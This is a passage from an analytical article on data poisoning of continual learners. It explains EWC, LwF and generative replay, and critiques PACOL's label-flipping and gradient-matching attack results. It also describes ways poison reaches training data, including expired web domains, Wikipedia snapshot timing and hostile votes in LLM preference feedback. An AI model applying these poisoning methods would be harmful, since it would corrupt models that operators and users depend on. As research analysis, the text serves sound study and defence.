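# Poisoning attacks on continual learners

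## How a continual learner is trained and how untrusted data reaches it

A continual learner is a machine learning model trained in stages, called tasks, as new data arrives. Each task has its own dataset, and the model usually has little or no access to data from earlier tasks. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, give the example of a household robot that arrives able to recognise common objects and then has to learn the ones in its new home. Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. A continual learner takes in new data for as long as its operator keeps updating it, so an attacker who supplies some of that data may get more than one chance to poison it. Poisoned data from one task can also harm the model's performance on another task whose own training data was clean.

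### Sequential training and forgetting

Split MNIST is the usual small test case. MNIST contains 60,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Split MNIST divides them into five tasks of two digits each, usually in numerical order, so the first task is 0 and 1 and the last is 8 and 9. Each task has roughly 12,000 training images. The network trains on the zeros and ones for a fixed number of steps, then moves on to the twos and threes, and never returns to an earlier task.

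At each step, ordinary training adjusts every parameter of the network to reduce the error on the current digits. The calculation does not include the digits of earlier tasks. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes how training on task B changes the weights that mattered for task A, causing an abrupt drop in performance on A known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Three types of incremental learning*, Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) trained a network on the five digit tasks in turn, then tested whether it could identify which of the ten digits an image showed. It got 19.9% right, about what it would score if it could recognise only the last two digits it had seen. The same network got 98.2% right under joint training, which uses the data of all five tasks at once.

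An operator could prevent forgetting by freezing the parameters, but the model would then learn nothing new. Researchers describe this as a trade-off between stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to acquire new knowledge. Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed the trade-off on a variant of MNIST in which each task shuffles the pixels in its own fixed way. When they penalised changes to all weights equally, performance on the first task fell much less, but the network could not learn the second task properly.

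### Three scenarios

How much a learner forgets depends a good deal on how it is tested. Van de Ven and colleagues distinguish three scenarios: the model is told which task each input belongs to, it is not told but does not need to identify the task, or it is not told and must identify the task itself.

In task-incremental learning, the model is given the task, so for an image from the first stage of split MNIST it only has to decide between 0 and 1. In domain-incremental learning, the model is not given the task, but the possible answers are the same for every task. In split MNIST, for example, the model decides whether a digit is even or odd. Learning to drive in one kind of weather after another is also domain-incremental. In class-incremental learning, the model must choose among all the classes met so far, so it has to tell a 1 from a 2 even though the two never appeared together in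 training. If $x$ is the input, $c$ the task and $y$ the answer within the task, the model must learn a mapping from $(x,c)$ to $y$ in task-incremental learning, from $x$ to $y$ in domain-incremental learning, and from $x$ to $(c,y)$ in class-incremental learning.

Papers on poisoning do not all use these definitions. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023), a study of attacks that force a learner to forget, uses "task incremental" for a set-up in which the model predicts classes without a task label. That is closer to what van de Ven and colleagues call class-incremental. It is therefore risky to compare attacks by scenario name alone.

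### How a learner holds on to old tasks

Regularisation-based methods add a penalty to the loss of the new task. The best known of them is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced. Write $w_i$ for the current value of parameter $i$ and $a_i$ for its value at the end of task A. Training on task B then minimises

$$J(w)=J_B(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-a_i)^2 .$$

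The first term is the ordinary loss on the new data. The second pulls each parameter $i$ back towards its old value like a spring, with $F_i$ setting the stiffness. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old task relative to the new one, so a larger $\lambda$ increases stability but reduces plasticity.

EWC estimates the importance $F_i$ from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), a recent application of the method, defines it as an expectation over the data. For $N$ training examples $(x_k,y_k)$ that comes to the average

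$$F_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y_k\mid x_k,w)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2 .$$

For each parameter $i$, the method takes examples from the task just learned, measures how steeply the log-probability of the correct answer changes as the parameter moves, and averages the squared slopes. Parameters with steep slopes are held more strongly to their current values during later training.

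The justification for EWC comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of the parameters given both tasks depends only on the loss for task B and the probability of the parameters given task A, so that second quantity contains everything the learner needs to know about A. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023) applies the same recursion to the five tasks of split MNIST, where an exact calculation would give the same result as training on all five together. The exact calculation is intractable for a neural network, so EWC uses a Gaussian approximation centred on the old values $a_i$, with the Fisher values as its precision.

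EWC calculates each parameter's importance without checking whether the training data is trustworthy. If a task's data contains poison, EWC can therefore strongly resist changes to the parameters that encode it. In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) base their case against EWC on this problem, arguing that a method built to retain what it has learned will also retain misinformation. Their argument is based on how EWC works, and experiments are needed to show how long poison actually lasts.

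Learning without forgetting (LwF), the method of Li and Hoiem, protects the model's outputs where EWC protects its parameters. Before training on a new task, the operator runs the new images through the old model and records its responses. Training then minimises

$$\lambda_o\,\mathcal{L}_{old}(y_o,\hat y_o)+\mathcal{L}_{new}(y_n,\hat y_n)+\mathcal{R},$$

where $y_o$ are the recorded responses, $y_n$ the correct labels for the new task, the hatted symbols the current model's outputs, and $\mathcal{R}$ a standard penalty on large weights. No old image is needed. Li and Hoiem concede that new images may be a poor sample of the old task. For security there is a further consequence, which follows from the formula: whoever supplies the new images influences both main terms, the one that teaches the new task and the one that preserves the old.

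Replay mixes old material into new training. In its stored form the operator keeps a few examples of each earlier class and trains on them alongside the new data. The stock takes up memory, and some operators may not keep old data at all. Deep generative replay, from Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, avoids the store by training a second network, the generator $G$, to produce imitations of past inputs. The model that does the actual task is the solver $S$. To learn task $i$, it adjusts its parameters $\theta_i$ so as to minimise

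$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}[L(S(x;\theta_i),y)]+(1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}[L(S(x';\theta_i),S(x';\theta_{i-1}))].$$

The imitations $x'$ have no true labels, so the learner uses the previous solver's answers as labels. The ratio $r$ sets the weight of the real new data. Liu and Ditzler give its typical value as one divided by the number of tasks so far, so at the fifth task the new data get a fifth of the weight. Either kind of memory can be poisoned.

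Van de Ven and colleagues compared these methods on split MNIST. The figures are final accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five tasks and 20 runs.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
| Stored replay, 100 images per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
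| Deep generative replay | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

EWC's accuracy in the class-incremental scenario is so low even without an attack that a small drop under attack is poor evidence of robustness. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that EWC and LwF fail in this scenario because neither offers a way to compare classes that never appeared together. Generative replay does well on simpler images but not on harder ones. On a ten-task version of CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, it scored 9.7% in the class-incremental scenario, against 37.6% for stored replay.

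### The vocabulary of poisoning

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, sort attacks by the attacker's goal. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall performance. A targeted attack changes the output only for particular inputs. A backdoor attack teaches the model to link a trigger, such as a small grey square in the corner of an image, with an output the attacker chooses, while the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger.

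The target task is the one whose performance the attacker wants to harm, and the poisoned task is the one whose training data the attacker has altered. In continual learning these often differ. For example, an attacker might poison the training data for the digits 8 and 9 so that the model forgets 0 and 1, which it learned much earlier. Such an attack falls between indiscriminate and targeted attacks, because it harms one whole task but spares the others.

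The attacker can also choose whether to change a sample's label or its image. Label flipping gives samples wrong labels, for instance by labelling a zero as "one". In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes the image but keeps the correct label. Liu and Ditzler limit how much their attack can change any single pixel. Pawlak and colleagues use ordinary image corruptions such as blur, without optimising them against the model.

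The poison rate is the share of the poisoned task's training samples that the attacker controls. On split MNIST, a rate of 1% is about 120 images. Published percentages can't always be compared directly, because papers calculate them from different totals. Pawlak and colleagues report one attack as 5% of the full CIFAR-100 training data, but all the poisoned images are in a single ten-class task, where they make up half of the images. Such concentration is feasible in continual learning because one supplier might well provide all the data for a small stage, though it could hardly provide half of a large joint dataset.

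Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In Liu and Ditzler's scheme, a white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the data of both the incoming task and the target task, but not EWC's importance values or the replay generator. A grey-box attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, and a black-box attacker knows neither. The grey-box and black-box attackers still have an auxiliary sample of data from the target task, which they use to train a stand-in model. Such a sample is easy to get for handwritten digits, which anyone can download, but hard to get for a hospital's private scans. Pawlak and colleagues assume an attacker with less access, who sees only the data of one task.

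### Routes into the stream

Most poisoning experiments start with the poison already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could put it there. Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the domains behind those addresses have since expired, and anyone can buy them and serve different images. The paper estimates that about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. Across ten datasets, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. The buyer can change the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the list, so this attack resembles clean-label poisoning.

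The paper's other attack exploits the timing of Wikipedia's periodic snapshots. Volunteers revert vandalism within minutes on average, but the site copies articles into each snapshot in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied gets the false text into a permanent copy, even if moderators revert the edit afterwards. An operator who updates a model from each new snapshot is training a continual learner on data that arrives on a known schedule.

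These estimates date from 2022 and 2023. The researchers notified the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted checks that compare each downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original. At the time, the researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

Untrusted data can also reach a model through user feedback. Companies that run chatbots periodically retrain them on users' votes on answers, and *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) points out that such data typically come from users "in the wild", some of whom may be hostile. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can only write prompts and vote, like an ordinary user. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true and a false statement and votes for the false one whenever it comes up. The paper reports that hundreds of these interactions can make the model assert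 the false statement in other contexts.

To estimate the largest possible effect, Hillel and colleagues also put falsehoods directly into the training set, where they made up 10% of 2,000 examples. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers, while its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. The main results come from simulated feedback to Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model. A single user of a commercial service would struggle to supply a tenth of all votes. Hillel and colleagues also call the effects persistent, but in their abstract they report that the effects appear under two training objectives, KTO and DPO, not that they survive a later round of clean training.

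There is some evidence that harmful feedback occurs in practice. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real chat log in which a user praises the model for an answer that broke its safety rules. It is unknown whether the user meant to influence training. Paid annotators could also poison the data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises an attack in which a malicious annotator reverses preference labels, the language-model equivalent of label flipping.

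Operators also take in data from outside organisations. Pawlak and colleagues consider an operator with several providers, each of whom sees only its own contribution and does not know when the operator will use it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies how the wish to do well on a benchmark can lead operators to accept such data. One of its experiments shows that poisoned data can enter training without having the full intended effect. When 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned, the models learned to favour the attacker's answer on nearly all of those pairs but produced such answers only to a limited extent on new prompts. The paper suggests that DPO, which trains a model to rank one answer above another, does not directly make the preferred answer likely. Hillel and colleagues obtained a much stronger effect at the same nominal rate, so the poisoning rate alone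 is a poor predictor of how well an attack works.

Liu and Ditzler add sensor networks and health monitors to the list of streams, but with less evidence, since their experiments insert poison directly into image benchmarks. They measure what hostile data would do after it reaches the learner and don't show how an attacker would take over a sensor.

### Why the operator may not notice

Testing the model on every old task after each update could reveal lost skills, but the operator often can't do this. Li and Hoiem note that old data may be unrecorded, proprietary or too cumbersome to reuse, which is why methods that need no old data exist. Without old examples, the operator may not notice that a model can no longer recognize zeros and ones if it still recognizes eights and nines. Even an operator who notices the loss may attribute it to ordinary forgetting, which happens in continual learners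 without an attack.

Pawlak and colleagues observe that, for the current task, the operator in practice splits the new batch to make a validation set, the held-out data used to check training. If the batch is poisoned, so is the validation set, and the model can score reasonably well on images with the same corruption it trained on. The operator has no independent figure to compare that score with, because nobody knows beforehand what accuracy an unfamiliar task should give.

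The difficulty is smaller for an operator who can keep a few hundred trusted test images from each task, which is far less data than the training sets. Testing the model on these images would reveal a collapse in accuracy on zeros and ones, whatever its cause, but not a backdoor, because a backdoored model still classifies images without the trigger correctly.

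## Mislabelled samples from an old task

The simplest way to make a continual learner forget a task is to train it on mislabelled samples from that task. On split MNIST, the attacker waits until the model has learned zeros and ones, then slips some mislabelled images of them into a later batch of eights and nines. The operator trains on that batch as usual, and the model learns to misclassify zeros and ones while it learns the new digits.

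In ordinary label flipping, the mislabelled samples are in the same dataset as the correct ones. In the continual version, the attacker mislabels samples from the target task and adds them to the training data of a later task. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that victims may detect label flipping from abnormal test errors. In the continual version, these errors appear on the old task, which the operator may no longer have the data to test.

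Earlier attacks on continual learners also used false labels, but combined them with a backdoor. Umer, Dawson and Polikar added images with a visible pattern and a false label to the training data of an EWC learner. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021) extended the attack to generative replay and other regularisation-based methods. The attacker has to add the pattern to a test image to get the wrong answer. Liu and Ditzler leave the pattern out, so their attack reduces accuracy on ordinary images of the old task.

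The attacker needs images from the old task and control over some labels in the new batch, but does not need to know anything about the model. Pawlak and colleagues assume a single-task attacker, who could carry out this attack only if the old task's images were easy to find elsewhere.

### The objective and the two gradients

Let $A$ be the data of the target task, which the model learned without any poison, and let $B_1,\dots,B_m$ be the clean data of the $m$ tasks after it. The attacker adds a set of samples $P_n$ to each $B_n$. In this notation, the objective that Liu and Ditzler give the attacker is

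$$\max_{P_1,\dots,P_m} L(w^*;A),\quad\text{where } w^* \text{ minimises } \sum_{n=1}^{m}L(w;B_n\cup P_n).$$

In the first part, the attacker chooses the added samples to maximize the trained model's loss on the target task, without modifying $A$ itself. The second part is the operator's ordinary training, which finds parameters $w^*$ that fit the later tasks together with those samples.

This problem is hard to solve directly, because evaluating one candidate set of samples means running the operator's training to the end. Label flipping avoids the search for the best set. The attacker takes a random subset of the target task and changes the labels. If there are two classes, coded −1 and 1, the attacker multiplies each label by −1. If there are more, the attacker adds a random number to the label and wraps round, so with ten classes a 7 shifted by 5 becomes a 2. Other researchers have looked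 for the most harmful label flips, but Liu and Ditzler flip at random, so this attack could probably do more harm than their results show.

The effect on training is easiest to see in a single step of gradient descent, ignoring any penalty or replay. Li and Ditzler (2022), in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, the earlier paper on which PACOL builds, split the step into two parts:

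$$w_{\text{next}}=w-\eta\,\nabla L(w;B)-\eta\,\nabla L(w;P).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ is the clean data of the poisoned task, and $P$ is the set of old images with false labels. The first gradient is clean and trains the model on the new task, the second is malicious, and training adds the two. Following the malicious gradient makes the false labels more probable. Since the probabilities of all answers sum to one, this tends to make the right answer less probable.

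The formula gives both gradients the same weight. In practice, training averages the loss over samples, so when 1% of the data is mislabelled, the malicious gradient has about a hundredth of the weight. Each mislabelled sample can still have a large effect, because under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, a sample's gradient is larger the worse the model's answer fits the label. With two classes and a model that gives the right answer a probability of $q$, a correctly labelled sample pushes the model's output score towards the right answer with strength $1-q$, and a mislabelled one pushes it the other way with strength $q$. If the model has learned the task well, with $q=0.99$, one mislabelled sample pushes 99 times as hard as one correctly labelled sample.

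The correct samples of the old task would be enough to balance the mislabelled ones in joint training, but they are no longer available in sequential training.

### A worked example with one parameter

The following example uses invented numbers and does not model any particular experiment. Suppose task A depends on one parameter, $u$, and its loss is $\tfrac12(u-1)^2$, which is lowest at $u=1$. The model answers A correctly as long as $u$ is positive. Task B's clean data does not involve $u$. The attacker adds mislabelled A samples to B, equal in number to a fraction $p=1\%$ of B's clean samples. The loss on these samples is $\tfrac12(u+1)^2$, which pulls $u$ towards −1.

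**Joint training.** If A and B are the same size, training on both at once minimises

$$\tfrac12(u-1)^2+\tfrac{p}{2}(u+1)^2,$$

which gives $u=(1-p)/(1+p)=0.98$. There are a hundred correct A samples for every mislabelled one, so the poison barely moves $u$ and the model still answers A correctly.

**Sequential training without a penalty.** The model arrives at task B with $u=1$. The data for A is no longer there, and clean B data has no effect on $u$, so the only gradient acting on it is the poison's, $p(u+1)$. Each step multiplies the distance between $u$ and −1 by $1-\eta p$. After $n$ steps,

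$$u=-1+2(1-\eta p)^n .$$

With a learning rate of $\eta=0.1$, $u$ is 0.21 after 500 steps and −0.99 after 5,000. It converges to −1 for any poison rate $p$ above zero, and $p$ only affects how quickly. At 1%, $u$ turns negative after about 690 steps, at 3% after about 230, and at 5% after about 140. Training ten times as long helps the attacker about as much as poisoning ten times as many samples. An operator who trains only briefly on each task therefore gets some unintended protection.

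**Sequential training with a penalty.** A regularisation-based method would add $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(u-1)^2$ to hold $u$ near its old value. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the whole family of such methods in one form, as the average loss on the new task plus a weighted squared distance from the previous parameters. With a single parameter, the weighting reduces to the number $\lambda$. The pull of the penalty and the pull of the poison balance when $\lambda(u-1)+p(u+1)=0$, so

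$$u=\frac{\lambda-p}{\lambda+p}.$$

Once $u$ has settled at this value, further training makes no difference. What counts is how large $\lambda$ is relative to $p$. With $\lambda=0.05$, $u$ ends at 0.67 when $p$ is 1%, at 0.25 when it is 3% and at 0 when it is 5%. A penalty that copes well with a low poison rate can thus fail at a rate only a few times higher. (This $\lambda$ is not on the same scale as the settings in the experiments below, where the method also multiplies the penalty by each parameter's importance.)

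Poisoning a second task can do further damage if the penalty pulls the parameters towards their values at the end of the most recent task, as it does in Hu and Duan's form. With $\lambda=0.05$ and $p=1\%$, $u$ is then 0.67 after one poisoned task and 0.39 after two, because the second task starts from a value that the first has already shifted. If the penalty kept pulling towards the original $u=1$, $u$ would still be 0.67 after the second poisoned task. Hu and Duan regard the attacker's chance to bias a model over several tasks as a vulnerability specific to continual learning.

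A real network differs from this example in at least two relevant ways. Its tasks share parameters, so training on clean data from task B also changes parameters that task A depends on, which is ordinary forgetting. It also has many parameters, so it may be able to memorise the mislabelled images individually without changing its answers on the rest of task A.

### Measured damage in PACOL

Liu and Ditzler tested the attack on four streams of five tasks each. In three of them, each task contains a different pair of classes. Split MNIST uses handwritten digits, split SVHN uses digits from photographs of house numbers, and split CIFAR-10 uses ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The fourth, rotated MNIST, includes all ten handwritten digits in every task but turns them by a different angle in each.

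Liu and Ditzler always targeted task 1. They trained the model on clean data for the first three tasks, then added poisoned samples to tasks 4 and 5, at 1%, 3% or 5% of those tasks' training samples. They then measured accuracy on clean images from all five tasks. Because the poisoned tasks came last, the model was tested before any later clean training could have repaired it.

They attacked four learners. One used deep generative replay and the other three used regularisation: EWC, which keeps a separate penalty for each past task; online EWC, which keeps a single running penalty; and synaptic intelligence (SI), which estimates each parameter's importance during training. The table gives percentage accuracy on task 1 under label flipping.

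| Learner and data | No poison | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative replay, rotated MNIST | 93.3 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 16.5 |
| Generative replay, split MNIST | 87.1 | 22.9 | 8.9 | 4.3 |
| Generative replay, split SVHN | 71.0 | 35.5 | 20.1 | 14.7 |
| EWC, rotated MNIST | 63.2 | 60.8 | 41.1 | 33.0 |
| Online EWC, rotated MNIST | 64.8 | 54.0 | 41.9 | 32.4 |
| SI, rotated MNIST | 54.5 | 44.7 | 29.5 | 21.4 |

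The attack had a much weaker effect on Split CIFAR-10. With generative replay, a 1% poisoning rate lowered task 1 accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%, and a 3% rate lowered it to about 72%.

The attack was also very selective on split MNIST. At the 1% rate, accuracy on the two poisoned tasks hardly changed, falling from 99.2% to 99.0% on task 4 and from 98.1% to 98.0% on task 5. An operator who tested only the newest digits would have seen nothing wrong. Average accuracy over all five tasks fell from 93.6% to 81.7%, much less than the 64-point loss on task 1.

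On rotated MNIST, some of the damage spread to task 2. With generative replay and a 1% poisoning rate, accuracy on that task fell from 95.8% to 89.6%, while accuracy on tasks 3, 4 and 5 stayed within one percentage point of the clean scores. If the digits in task 2 are rotated by nearly the same angle as those in task 1, the model may have applied the wrong labels to them because they look similar, but Liu and Ditzler do not examine this.

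"Forgetting" may not always be the right word for these losses. The attack could erase what the model knew about zeros and ones, or teach it something false about them. On split MNIST the model chooses among the digits of all five tasks, so a model that had forgotten task 1 and answered only with later digits would score 0% on that task. A score of 4.3% therefore fits either explanation. The model's wrong answers would help to settle the question, but the paper reports only accuracy.

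EWC's drop at 1% could also be chance, because the 95% intervals overlap (63.2 ± 3.3 without poison and 60.8 ± 1.9 with it). Online EWC and SI, with the same network and data, each lost about ten points at that rate, so the EWC result does not show that penalties in general protect against a 1% attack. At 3%, EWC lost 22 points, about as much as the other two.

### Results at a higher rate

Li and Ditzler had already tried label flipping at 10%, poisoning every task after the first. They used this as a baseline for a clean-label attack, which did less damage and was the forerunner of the one in PACOL. Only the label-flipping figures matter here, and they again give accuracy on task 1, in per cent, averaged over five runs.

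| Learner | Rotated MNIST, no poison | Rotated MNIST, 10% | MNIST Fellowship, no poison | MNIST Fellowship, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 73.2 | 34.0 | 66.7 | 4.8 |
| Online EWC | 67.5 | 25.0 | 69.4 | 2.6 |
| SI | 59.0 | 27.0 | 66.0 | 3.8 |

MNIST Fellowship is a stream of three datasets: handwritten digits, items of clothing and another set of handwritten characters. The near-total loss of accuracy on the digits shows that a regularisation-based learner is vulnerable to this attack when the poison rate is high enough. Accuracy on the later tasks again changed little. Under EWC, it went from 40.6% to 38.9% on the clothing and from 82.1% to 82.2% on the characters.

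On rotated MNIST, the side effects were the opposite of those Liu and Ditzler found with replay. Under EWC, accuracy on task 2 rose from 81.2% to 87.3%, although the attacker had poisoned task 2 as well. Li and Ditzler do not explain the rise, but it suggests that an attacker who wants to harm one task can't easily predict how the attack will affect neighbouring tasks.

Li and Ditzler suggest that EWC is the most robust of the three methods on rotated MNIST because it keeps separate importance values for each task, which stops parameters from drifting too far from what the first task needed. In the worked example, this is the penalty that keeps pulling towards the original $u=1$. The idea is plausible, but it rests mainly on their clean-label results. Under label flipping, EWC lost 39 points, more than SI (32) but less than online EWC (43). The losses at 3% and 5% in PACOL don't show a clear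 advantage for EWC either.

The later paper extends the earlier one and comes from the same research group, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

### How many images the attack needed

Neither paper gives the number of mislabelled images in its main experiments, but the dataset sizes allow good estimates. On split MNIST, a 1% rate in both poisoned tasks means about 240 images in total, or 0.4% of the training images in the stream. Each task in split CIFAR-10 has 10,000 training images, so the same rate means 100 per task and 200 in total. On rotated MNIST, where each task can use all 60,000 digits, it means about 600 per task and 1,200 in total.

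A separate experiment in PACOL on filtering out the poison gives a partial check. Liu and Ditzler poisoned 1% of one task and reported the percentage of poisoned images each filter removed. The percentages fit a total of 126 poisoned images on a version of rotated MNIST with only zeros and ones. For instance, the recurring figure of 1.59% is two out of 126. The percentages for split CIFAR-10 fit a total of 100.

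If each task has 60,000 images, Li and Ditzler inserted about 6,000 mislabelled images into each poisoned task at the 10% rate, for a total of 24,000 on rotated MNIST and 12,000 on MNIST Fellowship. These experiments provide little evidence on whether a small number of samples is enough. The best evidence is the split MNIST result, in which about 240 images reduced a generative replay learner's accuracy on task 1 from 87.1% to 22.9%.

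The model also trains on each mislabelled image many times. In the experiments with EWC, online EWC and SI, each task lasted 5,000 steps with 128 images per step. At a 1% poison rate, the model trains on mislabelled images about 6,400 times per poisoned task, or roughly eleven times for each of the 600 images. In the worked example, this kind of repetition lets a low poison rate eventually do as much damage as a high one.

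### Why the damage varies

A penalty strong enough to resist poison may also prevent the model from learning the new task. The EWC learner in PACOL seems to have had this problem. Even without poison, it reached only 65.9% on task 5 of rotated MNIST. In an earlier paper, Li and Ditzler reached 90.4% on task 5 with a network of the same size and a much weaker penalty (750, compared with 5,000 in PACOL). EWC's small loss at 1% may therefore be partly because the network was learning little of anything in the poisoned tasks. Testing this would require running the same attack at several penalty strengths and reporting accuracy on both the old task and the new ones.

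The images probably explain why split CIFAR-10 suffered so little. Stiffness cannot, because Liu and Ditzler used the same type of network, replay method and number of training steps for split SVHN, where a 1% rate halved accuracy on task 1. House numbers vary in colour and background, but one "1" looks much like another, so what the model learns from a hundred mislabelled 1s may carry over to the rest. Photographs of aeroplanes and cars vary much more, and the model may have memorised the mislabelled ones as exceptions.

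*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* reports that neural networks overfit to wrong labels and have no built-in way to tell them from right ones. This makes memorisation likely, but it does not show how far the error spreads to images the network has not seen. Liu and Ditzler could have distinguished memorisation from a spreading error by reporting how the model classified the mislabelled training images. If it gave those images their false labels but still recognised other aeroplanes and cars, memorisation would be the better explanation.

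The result for generative replay is the most surprising, because replay ought to help. Liu and Ditzler note the intuition that replayed samples act as a correct memory opposing the false one. At task 5, the new data typically gets a fifth of the weight, and the imitations of task 1 also get a fifth if replay covers the four earlier tasks evenly. At a poison rate of 1%, the imitations then outweigh the mislabelled images by a hundred to one, the same ratio as in joint training, and the worked example would put $u$ at 0.98. Instead, accuracy on task 1 fell by 44 points on rotated MNIST and by 64 on split MNIST.

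So the replayed samples can't have had the same effect as real, correctly labelled ones. One possible reason is that the imitations differ visibly from real images. The mislabelled samples are the only real images of task 1 in the new training data, so the network could learn to label imitations correctly and real images wrongly, and the test contains real images. Another possible reason is that the imitations' labels may also be wrong, because the previous model assigns them and by task 5 that model has already trained on the poisoned task 4. Both explanations are conjectures, and PACOL includes no experiment that would decide between them.

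### Comparing replay with EWC

Liu and Ditzler conclude that generative replay is more vulnerable than the regularisation-based methods. On rotated MNIST, the only stream on which they tested both, a 1% rate lowered the replay learner's accuracy by 44 points and the EWC learner's by 2. But the comparison is unfair. The replay learner used a convolutional network, which is designed for images, while the EWC learner used a simpler, fully connected one. The replay learner's accuracy on task 1 also started at 93.3%, compared with 63.2% for EWC, so it had further to fall.

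To allow for the difference in starting accuracy, each learner's loss can be measured as a share of its accuracy above 10%, the score expected from guessing among ten digits. At the 1% rate, the replay learner lost 52% of this accuracy and EWC lost 4%. At the 5% rate, they lost 92% and 57%. The gap is smaller at the higher rate, but this kind of adjustment can't remove the effect of using different networks.

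The ranking also depends on whether the operator cares about final accuracy or points lost. At a 1% poisoning rate, SI lost far fewer points than replay, but replay still scored higher on task 1, with 49.6% against 44.7%. At 5%, SI scored higher, with 21.4% against 16.5%. To find out which method resists poison better, an experimenter would have to give both the same network and tune them to similar clean accuracy before adding any poison.

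Liu and Ditzler claim that label flipping does significantly more damage in continual learning than in offline training, and the worked example gives a good reason to expect this. However, they also omit a more basic comparison, a joint-training run with the same mislabelled images. This would be simple to do on split MNIST by training one network on all five pairs of digits together, including the 240 mislabelled zeros and ones, and testing it on clean zeros and ones. With more than 12,000 correctly labelled zeros and ones in the same training set, the damage would probably be small. Without such a run, we don't know how much extra damage sequential training causes.

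## Altered samples with correct labels

In a clean-label attack, the attacker makes small changes to the new task's own images, leaving their labels correct, so that training on them harms performance on the old task. These changes are harder to spot than mislabelled zeros in a batch of eights and nines, which do a lot of damage but are obvious to anyone who looks through the batch.

### Matching the gradient of a mislabelled sample

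A training sample changes a network's parameters only through its gradient, so two images that look nothing alike have the same effect on a training step if their gradients are equal. Li and Ditzler used this fact to turn label flipping into a clean-label attack, and Liu and Ditzler developed the method further in PACOL. The attacker computes the gradient that mislabelled samples of the target task would produce, then alters samples of the current task until their gradient, under their correct labels, is close to it. The attacker uses the mislabelled samples only to compute the target gradient and never adds them to the operator's data.

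Let $P$ be the mislabelled samples of the old task, $Q$ the altered samples of the current task with their correct labels, and $w$ the model's parameters. The attacker solves

$$\min_{Q}\; d\big(\nabla L(w;Q),\,\nabla L(w;P)\big),$$

where no pixel in $Q$ may move more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, Li and Ditzler set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 steps between black and white. Liu and Ditzler used the same limit against regularisation-based methods and 16 steps against generative replay. They call such changes imperceptible, though on the plain black background of a handwritten digit a change of 25 steps may well be visible.

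The function $d$ measures how far apart two gradients $g$ and $h$ are. PACOL uses two versions, the squared Euclidean distance and the negative cosine similarity:

$$d_2(g,h)=\lVert g-h\rVert^2,\qquad d_{\cos}(g,h)=-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}.$$

Euclidean distance compares both direction and length, while cosine similarity compares only direction. Suppose the template gradient is $(10,0)$ and the altered samples produce $(0.1,0)$. Their cosine distance is −1, the best possible value, even though the samples' gradient is only a hundredth as long as the attacker needs. Their squared Euclidean distance is about 98. Li and Ditzler used the cosine throughout. Liu and Ditzler used the Euclidean distance for the MNIST streams and the cosine for split SVHN and split CIFAR-10, but did not compare the two on the same data.

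With gradient matching, the attacker doesn't have to run the operator's whole training to evaluate each candidate set of samples. However, the match holds only for the parameters at which the attacker computed it, and it can weaken as training changes them. Li and Ditzler compute the template once for each batch, using the model from before the new task. In PACOL, the attacker alters the samples, trains a copy of the model on them for one step, recomputes the template and repeats, so that the same samples stay useful for longer.

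The correct label also limits how close the match can get. Under cross-entropy, a training step raises the model's score for the labelled answer and lowers the score for every other answer in proportion to its current probability. Training on a zero labelled "one" therefore lowers the score for "zero" and raises the score for "one". Training on an altered eight with its correct label can also lower the score for "zero", provided the model currently mistakes the image for a zero, but it raises the score for "eight" instead of "one". The most useful alteration would then make an eight resemble a zero to the model but not to a person. However, the image still contains the shape of an eight, and the model may learn to classify it by that shape with little change to how it classifies zeros. This argument comes from the loss function, and neither paper checks whether its altered images work this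 way.

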